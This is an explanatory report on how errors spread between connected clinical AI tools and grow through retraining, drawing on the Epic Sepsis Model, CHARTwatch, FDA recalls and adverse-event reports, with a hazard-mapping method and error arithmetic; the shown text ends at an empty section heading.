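# Connected and self-retraining clinical AI: how failures compound and how to guard against them

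## What connected and self-retraining clinical AI is

Clinical AI is software that helps care for patients by applying patterns from earlier patients' data. It relies on a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a pulse and a blood test, into an output, such as a risk of cardiac arrest. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit known cases. Retraining sets them again using newer data, which produces a new version of the model.

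A hospital may run several such models at once. They are connected when the output of one reaches another, directly or through the patient's record. A model is self-retraining, in the broad sense, when it is trained again on records created while it was in use, including records that its predictions helped to shape. An error can pass from one connected model to another, and retraining can reintroduce it through the records it affected. Testing each product on its own can miss both problems.

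### One patient and four AI systems

For example, a 71-year-old woman in hospital with pneumonia might have four connected AI systems involved in her care. The first uses her pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level from a bedside monitor to calculate a deterioration score, an hourly estimate of how likely she is to need intensive care within a day. Her doctor has ordered a chest scan, and the second system arranges the scanner's queue partly by that score. The third drafts her daily note from the ward round and her record, for the doctor to edit and sign. The fourth uses the signed note to assign diagnosis codes for billing.

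Overnight the clip on her finger slips, and the monitor records an oxygen level of 82% when the true figure is 94%. Every program downstream of the clip works as intended, but the error spreads. Her deterioration score jumps, and the queue software moves her scan ahead of one for a man with a suspected clot in the lung, who waits two hours longer. The draft note mentions an episode of severe low oxygen, the doctor signs it at the end of a long shift, and the coding tool adds acute respiratory failure to her record.

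Coupling is a connection through which one system's output, fault or change alters what another system does. Systems can be coupled without a data link. The man with the suspected clot and the woman are connected only by the scanner they share, and the drafting tool affects the coding tool through text that a doctor signs. A deliberate improvement can also spread through a coupling, just as a fault can. If the maker of the deterioration score releases a version that scores everyone ten points higher, queue software with the old cut-off will treat more patients as urgent, even though nobody has changed that software. There are more couplings if one of the tools is an agent, which is an AI system that plans steps and uses other software to complete a task. Agents are usually built on a large language model (a model that produces text). An agent might order a repeat blood test as well as write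 about one.

In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the data that the same model later receives or learns from. Suppose the hospital retrains the deterioration score every spring and uses diagnosis codes to decide which past patients deteriorated. The woman's false diagnosis of respiratory failure then enters the training data as a real case of deterioration. One such record would hardly affect the retrained score, but a few hundred might.

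The loop can also occur when care is good. If her oxygen had really been falling, a nurse might have responded early to the high score, and treatment might have prevented the collapse. The record would then show a high score with no deterioration after it. A recorded outcome is contaminated in this way when it differs from what would have happened if the model had not prompted action. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists this kind of biased feedback among the problems for which health systems still lack agreed methods.

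### How much a model can change after release

The locked model is at one end of the range. Its parameters stay fixed after release, so it processes the same input the same way until someone replaces it. In 2022 Davis and colleagues wrote that health care still relied mostly on such static models, despite advances in algorithms that learn as data accumulate.

At the next step towards self-retraining, the owner replaces the model on a schedule, fitting each new version centrally and sending the same one to every customer. Each version is locked until the next release. The risk models of the American surgical quality programme, ACS NSQIP, follow this pattern. They are updated twice a year, and the surgical risk calculator carries a banner about recent changes.

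In local retraining, each hospital refits the model on its own patients. Vanderbilt University Medical Center built a model called VSAIL that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days, and planned to retrain it on more recent local data. When several hospitals retrain the same product, they end up running different models under one name, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the product will perform at another.

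A continuously learning model updates itself as new data arrive. "Adaptive" is the broader term for any model that changes after release by learning from new data, whether continuously or in scheduled steps.

The definition of continuous learning is disputed. The glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a model that adapts while retaining what it has learned, through changes that its maker typically validates in "a well-defined process". The law firm King & Spalding objects in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) that the international standard on which the entry is based requires only incremental training during operation, which would allow unattended updates. Under the FDA's wording, a continuously learning device might change in steps, much like a locked device that its maker often replaces.

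Across this range, a change can be manual or automatic, and it can apply everywhere or only locally. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff asked them to specify both for each planned change. Automatic local changes are the hardest to follow from outside, because no person releases them and each site may change differently.

Generative AI devices, which produce new text or images, can change even when their models are locked. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's view that such devices can also evolve through their prompts (the standing instructions to the model), retrieval strategies (how they look up documents) and guardrails. The note-drafting tool in the example could therefore behave differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, with the same parameters.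 Its maker may not control those parameters either. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) observes that the firms that build applications are usually not the ones that build the foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products share. The same paper notes that generative products can give different outputs for the same input, so a single repeat test cannot show whether anything has changed.

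A locked model is also exposed to drift, a change over time in patients, practice or data that makes its predictions less accurate. Its parameters do not adjust to the change. How much accuracy falls depends on which measure is used.

### Measuring whether a model is right

Suppose the deterioration score runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 go on to deteriorate, and it flags everyone above a chosen cut-off.

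| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). Lowering the cut-off would raise sensitivity by catching some of the 20 missed patients, but it would also lower specificity by adding false alarms.

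A nurse can't judge how far to trust an alarm from sensitivity and specificity alone. Of the 170 flagged patients, 80 deteriorate, a little under half. On a quieter ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so about one alarm in 13 is real.

Something similar happened at Vanderbilt, where Davis and colleagues tracked the number needed to screen (how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case) for the VSAIL model. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 it rose abruptly to a median of 136 because the medical centre had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group it stayed at about 22, so the model's performance there had hardly worsened.

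AUROC measures how well a model ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, without using a cut-off. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Pairing each of the 100 patients who deteriorate with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. If the patient who deteriorates has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If the model gives 200 patients a risk of 20%, about 40 of them should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every prediction leaves each patient in the same place in the order, so the AUROC is still 0.90, but every risk is now half what it should be. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years in which ranking stayed stable while calibration deteriorated.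 It also explains that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do.

Calibration probably deserves more attention in connected systems than it usually gets. A doctor who sees a risk of 10% can weigh it against how the patient looks, while queue software with a cut-off at 15% leaves her place in the queue unchanged.

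### How things stood in late 2026

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that it has authorised for sale. In September 2026, Mesko counted 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier (*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. All but 61 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The September update covers decisions only up to 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list.

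The total counts authorisations and does not show how many hospitals use each product. It is also incomplete because the FDA identifies devices from their public summaries, and its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves devices without a published summary for a later update. A device can also be listed without evidence that it benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared up to early December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Lunde counted devices one at a time, so even those three offer little guidance on how products behave in combination.

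According to Mesko, no device on the list used generative AI as of September 2026. The FDA is still working out how it would evaluate such a device. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on generative devices, which also covers agentic systems and monitoring after release. It took comments on the paper until 19 October.

The 1,614 entries on the FDA list don't show how many models hospitals have built or tuned themselves. The list covers products with marketing authorisation, and a hospital can run a model it wrote for its own wards without the model being listed. Vanderbilt had both kinds in operation: VSAIL, which it built, and LACE+, a readmission model from Ontario that it had adjusted to its own patients. But Vanderbilt is a single academic centre with a large informatics department, which makes it a poor basis for a national estimate.

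It is also unclear whether any authorised device retrains itself without human approval. There is a legal route for such devices through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which a regulator authorises a maker's future changes and the tests for each in advance. At the 2025 webinar, FDA staff confirmed that their guidance on PCCPs covers devices whose models update automatically, and urged makers to discuss such plans with the agency first. They did not say whether the agency had authorised a device of this kind, and *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, names none. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since neither the webinar nor the briefing set out to list them. One reason to expect few is that, according to King & Spalding, the guidance requires full design controls for every change, including validation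 of the entire device, which a continuously learning product could meet only by automating the checks.

### Who is responsible for what

The maker has the heaviest formal duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maker must run a quality management system, report adverse events and, for most AI-enabled devices, obtain authorisation before sale. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also plan how to find and fix security weaknesses. The maker generally has to return to the FDA before releasing a significant change that falls outside a plan the FDA has already authorised.

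US law does not treat all clinical software as a device. It excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility, software that serves as an electronic patient record, and decision support software that meets certain criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the example of the invented patient, the bedside monitor is a device. The deterioration score may be one, depending partly on whether her doctor can see why it rose, and the queue software may be one, depending on its intended use. The drafting and coding tools probably are not devices, because the FDA gives clinical documentation as an example of an administrative function. Yet the deterioration score in the example learns from outcomes that the coding tool supplies, so software that the FDA may never examine can alter software that it has authorised.

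Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals have "a right and duty" to monitor how models perform locally, wherever the models came from. A hospital has full control over a model it built itself, but a vendor's licence may forbid it to recalibrate or retrain a purchased one. It can then only report the problem, stop using the tool, or tolerate the problem until the next release. Smaller hospitals also have too few patients to easily tell real deterioration from chance.

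The clinician's role depends on how much the tool decides. The FDA glossary places products on a spectrum from assistive AI, which offers information to a human who decides, to autonomous AI, such as a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. With assistive tools, the clinician is meant to catch errors, as was the doctor who signed the pneumonia patient's note. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes this safeguard fragile. Davis and colleagues point out that users may also notice a failing tool before performance monitoring detects the problem.

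The connections between products fit badly into this division. When FDA staff described the impact assessment that accompanies a change control plan, they asked makers to consider effects on the device's other software functions and on the device as a whole, but not on another company's queue software two steps downstream. The maker of the deterioration score may not know that such software exists. The hospital does, or could, because it connected the two, and checking that connection falls to the hospital by default.

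## Starting from the failures already recorded

A hospital that has to check its own connections can start with failures that others have recorded. An assurer, who judges whether a system is safe enough to use, uses each failure to identify a hazard, or possible source of harm, to look for locally. For example, when a Toronto hospital changed how it measured troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the numbers reaching an AI model changed too. For another hospital, the hazard is that its laboratory will change a test without telling the people who run the models. The assurer then finds out which models use that test, what would reveal the change and how long it could go unnoticed.

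Each published evaluation examines one product closely at a few hospitals. Recall notices and adverse-event reports cover far more products, but they give little detail about each and often don't establish the cause.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals keep their records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

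In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients whose data were not used to develop it. They compared the model's scores with sepsis diagnoses across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

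Even the correct alerts were often for patients doctors were already treating. Of the 843 patients with sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. The study compared alerts with diagnoses and treatment, so it can't show how many patients were harmed. Some of the cases the model missed may have been obvious to doctors.

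Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. The researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called the definition "imprecise". Hospitals usually assign billing codes after the patient has gone home, so a model can predict them well without warning anyone in time.

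Later tests suggest that Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, but nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital therefore can't assume that the average applies to its own patients.

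The model's measured accuracy also depends on when in a patient's stay researchers take its scores. In a 2024 study of 77,000 adults at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole stay. But later in a stay, the record may include a blood culture or antibiotics that a doctor ordered because they suspected sepsis. The model may be picking up those suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics looks accurate but gives the doctor no new information.

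The number of sepsis alerts rose sharply early in the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alert counts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. On an average day, 9% of patients (953 of 10,159) triggered an alert three weeks before the first case, and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed healthier patients and so raised the percentage. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, and losing patients who rarely trigger alerts can't cause that. The extra alerts must have come from the patients who remained or arrived, either because they were sicker or because the model misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts can't separate these explanations. Even a correct alert might have prompted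 the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals, 9% of patients had an alert in the week of the first case, 11% the next week and 15% the week after. Staff might therefore have noticed the change a week or more before the pause if they had counted alerts per patient each week.

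Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had tuned it. Version 1, which ran silently in the background for comparison, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and version 2 did better at all four.

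| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases outside the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

One hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, where the equivalent is 14. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so three in ten of Michigan's sepsis patients had no usable score before the condition set in. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

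Hospitals can keep using an old version after an improved one is released. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan results.

### CHARTwatch's deployment in Toronto

CHARTwatch is an early warning system for the general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital or moving to intensive care, and it pages the ward team about patients at high risk. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe starting with a silent deployment in November 2019, in which the model ran on live data but did not alert staff. They planned four months of this and added six more because of the pandemic.

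During the silent period, the hospital switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test. The model would have treated every new result as if it came from the old test, so the team rescaled the values in its code. Earlier versions of the model also used medication records and nurses' notes, but the connections to those databases were unstable, and the team dropped both sources without losing performance. Then the pandemic moved patients to other units and created new clinical teams, so the developers had to make sure the software still found the right patients and paged the right people.

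The training data also contained data entry errors, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a breathing rate of 20,147. The developers trimmed each measurement to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles, which for temperature was 34.8 to 38.3 °C. This keeps extreme values from dominating the calculation, but a mistyped temperature could still enter it as a mild fever. Trimming would do little about the slipped finger clip in the pneumonia example, because an oxygen level of 82% is low but possible.

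After launch, the system was down for 52.5 of 14,016 hours, 32.5 of them because of unexpected events such as database or network failures. The scripts emailed the team whenever one failed, so outages were easy to notice. Old data is harder to notice. If the software can't extract new data, it can use an extract up to three hours old, and the score of a patient who is getting worse quickly could then be falsely reassuring.

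The team caught the input faults before any doctor acted on a score. Performance was fairly steady afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.79 in the silent test and 0.76 over the first 19 months of use. But the team had developed the model itself and had access to the hospital's databases. A hospital that buys a finished product may have nobody who can inspect or rescale its inputs.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

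A recall is a maker's decision to remove or correct a product it has already distributed, so a software patch can count as one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices then on the FDA's AI list to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with an AI model.

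Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that used the 510(k) route. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of them had been open for more than three years.

The total of 182 probably overstates the number of separate faults. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in five related products could count five times. But they could not include software fixes that makers never labelled as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the numbers, although the researchers had used the FDA's own database.

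A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed a slightly smaller set of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* also reports 43 recalls among 903 devices, but the two studies share a dataset, so neither confirms the other.

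The two research groups differ on how much prior testing matters. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with no information about a clinical study were recalled at 1.4 times the usual rate, but the plausible range of 0.8 to 3.5 is compatible with no difference. Hardware mattered more in their data, where makers had recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2% of software-only products.

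Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events and malfunctions reported by makers, hospitals and clinicians, and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries. They found reports of software problems for 38 devices, usage problems for 31 and wrong or unexpected output for 26. They conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls. In their figures, 12 of the recalled devices also had a report of a usage problem, but this doesn't establish that the problem led to the recall.

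The same data show how much the reports miss. The researchers found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that makers recalled. An assurer who finds no reports for a product has therefore learned very little. Searching is also awkward. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* points out that AI-enabled devices have no tracking code of their own, so researchers have to work from the FDA's list.

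*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether MAUDE, which covers all medical devices, captures the problems specific to AI. The doubt is reasonable, because a model that ranks patients slightly worse each month doesn't give a nurse an incident to report, as a frozen screen would.

### Injuries without an established cause

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, describes much more serious events. Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, announced that the software now used machine learning. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received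 reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025, these included alleged injuries to at least 10 patients.

Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

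Reports rose from eight to at least 100, but these counts don't account for how often surgeons used the system. If they used it far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if its safety hadn't changed. Lawsuits can also prompt people to report. It is also unclear whether the AI helped locate instruments. Acclarent says it identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, can't establish blame on their own and sometimes describe the same incident twice.

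Across all devices on the FDA's AI list, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Even those can be disputed. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one event, and attributed some of the others to how data was displayed or to "user confusion". An assurer should record TruDi as a severe hazard with an unknown cause, not as a documented AI failure.

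### Sorting the failures

The failures with a reasonably clear cause fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Recorded example | How it showed | How long it went unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Low sensitivity of Epic's version 1 | Researchers compared alerts with diagnoses | About three years from release to publication |
| Changed population | Surge in sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave | Nurses complained | Up to four weeks at Michigan |
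| Broken input | New troponin test in Toronto | Developers checked the data during silent deployment | Found before staff received alerts |
| Software fault | CHARTwatch outages | Failed scripts emailed the team | Hours at most |
| Misuse | Usage problems with 31 devices | Makers and users filed reports | Unknown |

In these examples, the failures that looked most like normal operation lasted longest. An outage stops the scores and a surge in alerts annoys people, but a model that ranks patients badly still produces plausible numbers. The sample is small, though, and includes only failures that somebody eventually found. The recall studies don't show how long faults went undetected, because the median of 458 days from authorisation to recall includes any time before the fault arose and any time after the maker knew about it.

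Some cases fit two kinds of failure. Vanderbilt's decision to apply its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients changed both how the model was used and the population it was used on. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by sorting risks by whether they come from the AI system, the clinician or the institution. This scheme would place the Vanderbilt change with the institution, which helps in deciding who is responsible, but sorting by kind of failure is more useful for deciding what to check.

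An assurer at the pneumonia patient's hospital could now write a first list of hazards. The deterioration score may never have ranked this hospital's patients well, and an outbreak or a newly opened ward may change whom it scores. A sensor may slip or a laboratory may change a test (a faulty glucose sensor would be a hazard of the same kind). The score may stop updating while the queue software keeps using the last value. The score can also be misused without anyone being careless, because the queue software uses a prediction of intensive care to measure how urgently a patient needs a scan, which is a different thing.

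### Failures that spread or grow through retraining

None of these records documents a failure that passed from one AI system to another, or one that grew because somebody retrained a model on data it had influenced. An assurer still has to infer both hazards from how the systems work.

For retraining, the closest thing to a recorded failure is a warning from Pou-Prom and colleagues that retraining CHARTwatch on outcomes contaminated by its own alerts could make it worse. They do not report that this has happened.

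The second version of the Epic model comes closer to a real case. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both steps and so help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after version 2 arrived. But version 1 had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the comparison would miss an effect common to both versions. All four health systems also tuned version 2 on their own past records. If those records date from the years of version 1's alerts, the new model learned partly from diagnoses that the old one had influenced. The study was not designed to measure the size of any such influence.

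The way incidents are reported makes a documented case of failure spreading from one AI system to another unlikely, even if such failures occur. Ren and colleagues found communication problems for 10 devices and compatibility problems for eight, but these categories show only that a product failed to work with something else. They don't record what another AI system then did with the missing or faulty data. Researchers also search for reports by maker and product name. If a false deterioration score delayed another patient's scan, any report would probably name the software that manages the scan queue, not the product that generated the score.

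## Mapping how one system's error reaches another

A hospital can work out how errors might pass between its AI systems by drawing a dependency map of its AI tools and the links between them, then asking what would happen if each link failed.

### Drawing the map

The map starts with a list of every AI tool in use, which some hospitals may find hard to write. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes most hospital AI as narrow tools attached to a single department or vendor system, and reports that executives struggle to see which AI systems exist and where they operate. The list should also include AI features that arrived in updates to existing software, because nobody will have bought those as AI.

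For each tool, the assurer records its inputs, its outputs, and the people and programs that use those outputs. An output may have more users than the tool's maker intended. In the example of the pneumonia patient, the deterioration score was meant for the ward team, but the scan queue also reads it. The hospital's IT staff can usually find such users by checking which programs read the score's field in the patient's record.

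The assurer then marks the data feeds that several tools share. The patient's oxygen reading goes into her score and also into the record behind her draft note, so one slipped finger clip can corrupt both. A doctor who compares the two may wrongly take their agreement as confirmation. The assurer also marks shared models, since products from different companies can run on the same foundation model. To find loops, the assurer follows each output forward to see whether it returns to a tool already on the path. Slow loops count too, such as one that closes only when the hospital retrains the score each spring.

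The last step is to ask what happens if the value passing along each link is wrong, late or missing.

| Link | Wrong | Late | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen sensor to deterioration score | A stable patient looks critical | The score describes her condition hours ago | The software may assume a normal value and hide a decline |
| Deterioration score to scan queue | Another patient waits longer | She keeps her old place while getting worse | She may drop to the back of the queue |
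| Patient record to draft note | The note describes an episode that never happened | The note omits the night's events | The doctor has to write the note |
| Signed note to coding tool | A false diagnosis enters her record | Her codes miss the date when the hospital extracts training data | Her illness goes uncoded |
| Diagnosis codes to retrained score | The new version learns from false cases | It learns nothing from recent patients | It treats real deterioration as an uneventful stay |

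A missing value can be the safest of these failures if the software shows a gap. If the software repeats the last value or fills in a typical one, staff may not know that anything is missing. The assurer can ask the maker which the product does, then check by disconnecting the feed on a test system.

Safety engineers have established methods for this kind of questioning. Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025) recommend two of them for hospital AI in *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare*. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, reviewers go through a process point by point and ask about departures from the plan, such as "more", "late" or "none". In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they list the ways each part can fail and rank them by severity and likelihood. The paper's hospital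 cases are illustrations, so it offers a reasonable procedure but no evidence that the procedure has prevented harm.

Some links connect a hospital's AI to systems outside the hospital. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes American hospitals and clinics that use AI to submit requests for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers use their own AI to sort and evaluate the requests. A false sentence in a note could therefore reach an insurer's model, which the hospital cannot inspect or switch off.

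### Tools that share a queue

A map of data flows would miss tools that affect each other by competing for the same staff or equipment. Four FDA researchers simulated this problem in radiology in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The FDA has cleared more than 87 products that move suspicious scans up a radiologist's reading queue. Most look for a single condition.

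In the simplest version of the simulation, one radiologist reads brain scans, and an AI tool moves patients with a suspected large vessel occlusion, a clot in a major brain artery, to the front of the queue. No tool looks for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer lining. Mastrianni and colleagues varied the tool's cut-off in a moderately busy clinic. Patients with clots gained most when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of the clot-free scans it examined. At that setting, patients with bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. With a looser cut-off, the benefit to patients with clots shrank and the delay for patients with bleeds grew to about 50 minutes.

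The radiologist reads no faster than before, so flagged patients are seen sooner only because everyone else waits longer. Each patient with a clot gained more time than each patient with a bleed lost, because a small group moved ahead of a large one. The tool's sensitivity and specificity don't measure this delay, since a clot detector is correct not to flag patients with bleeds.

Adding more tools makes the trade-off harder. A clinic can put every flagged scan in a single fast lane or rank the flags by how urgent each condition is. In the simulations, ranking generally saved more time for patients with the most urgent condition but delayed lower-priority patients more, and some of them also needed quick treatment. The researchers simulated a single radiologist to estimate the largest likely effects, so a department with several radiologists should see smaller ones.

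The map should include the scanners, intensive care beds and response teams that several tools compete for. Prediction models can also interfere with each other by changing which patients deteriorate, which in turn changes what each model learns from retraining.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a chain has three tools, each right in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three are right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of cases. If every error carries through the chain, the other 14.3% of cases end with at least one error. For a chain of *n* tools, each right with probability *p*, that share is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With tools that are each right in 95% of cases, it is 22.6% for five tools and 40.1% for ten.

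A downstream check lowers the figure. If a doctor reviews the final output and fully corrects 60% of the faulty cases, 5.7% of all cases still contain an error. But the doctor may also introduce errors into correct cases. If this happens in 2% of them, the total rises to 7.4%. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI systems that diagnose hospital patients step by step, found that corrective oversight repaired errors but could introduce new risks.

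The position of the check also matters. If the doctor catches 60% of the first tool's errors and reviews nothing later, 11.6% of cases end with an error, because the doctor never sees the second and third tools' mistakes. An early check can still be useful because it stops a bad value before other software acts on it.

Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues warn in the paper that a hallucination that seems harmless at first can do damage if someone later relies on it. A doctor might leave a slightly wrong phrase in a note because it doesn't affect today's treatment, and the coding tool might then turn it into a diagnosis.

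The calculation changes again if the errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur in the same cases. This is likely when tools share a data feed or an underlying model.

| How errors occur | Three-tool chain: cases with at least one error | Two tools doing the same task: cases both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same case | 15.0% | 0% |
| Independently | 14.3% | 0.25% |
| Always in the same case | 5.0% | 5.0% |

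When two tools tend to be wrong about the same patients, their errors affect fewer patients in total, which makes the chain look better but makes one tool much less useful as a check on the other. If each tool is wrong in one case in 20, a hospital might expect both to be wrong in only one case in 400. But if they always fail together, the true figure is one in 20, and the second tool adds nothing as a check.

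None of these percentages measures harm. A misspelt address and a missed clot each count as one error.

### A simulated chain with a feedback loop

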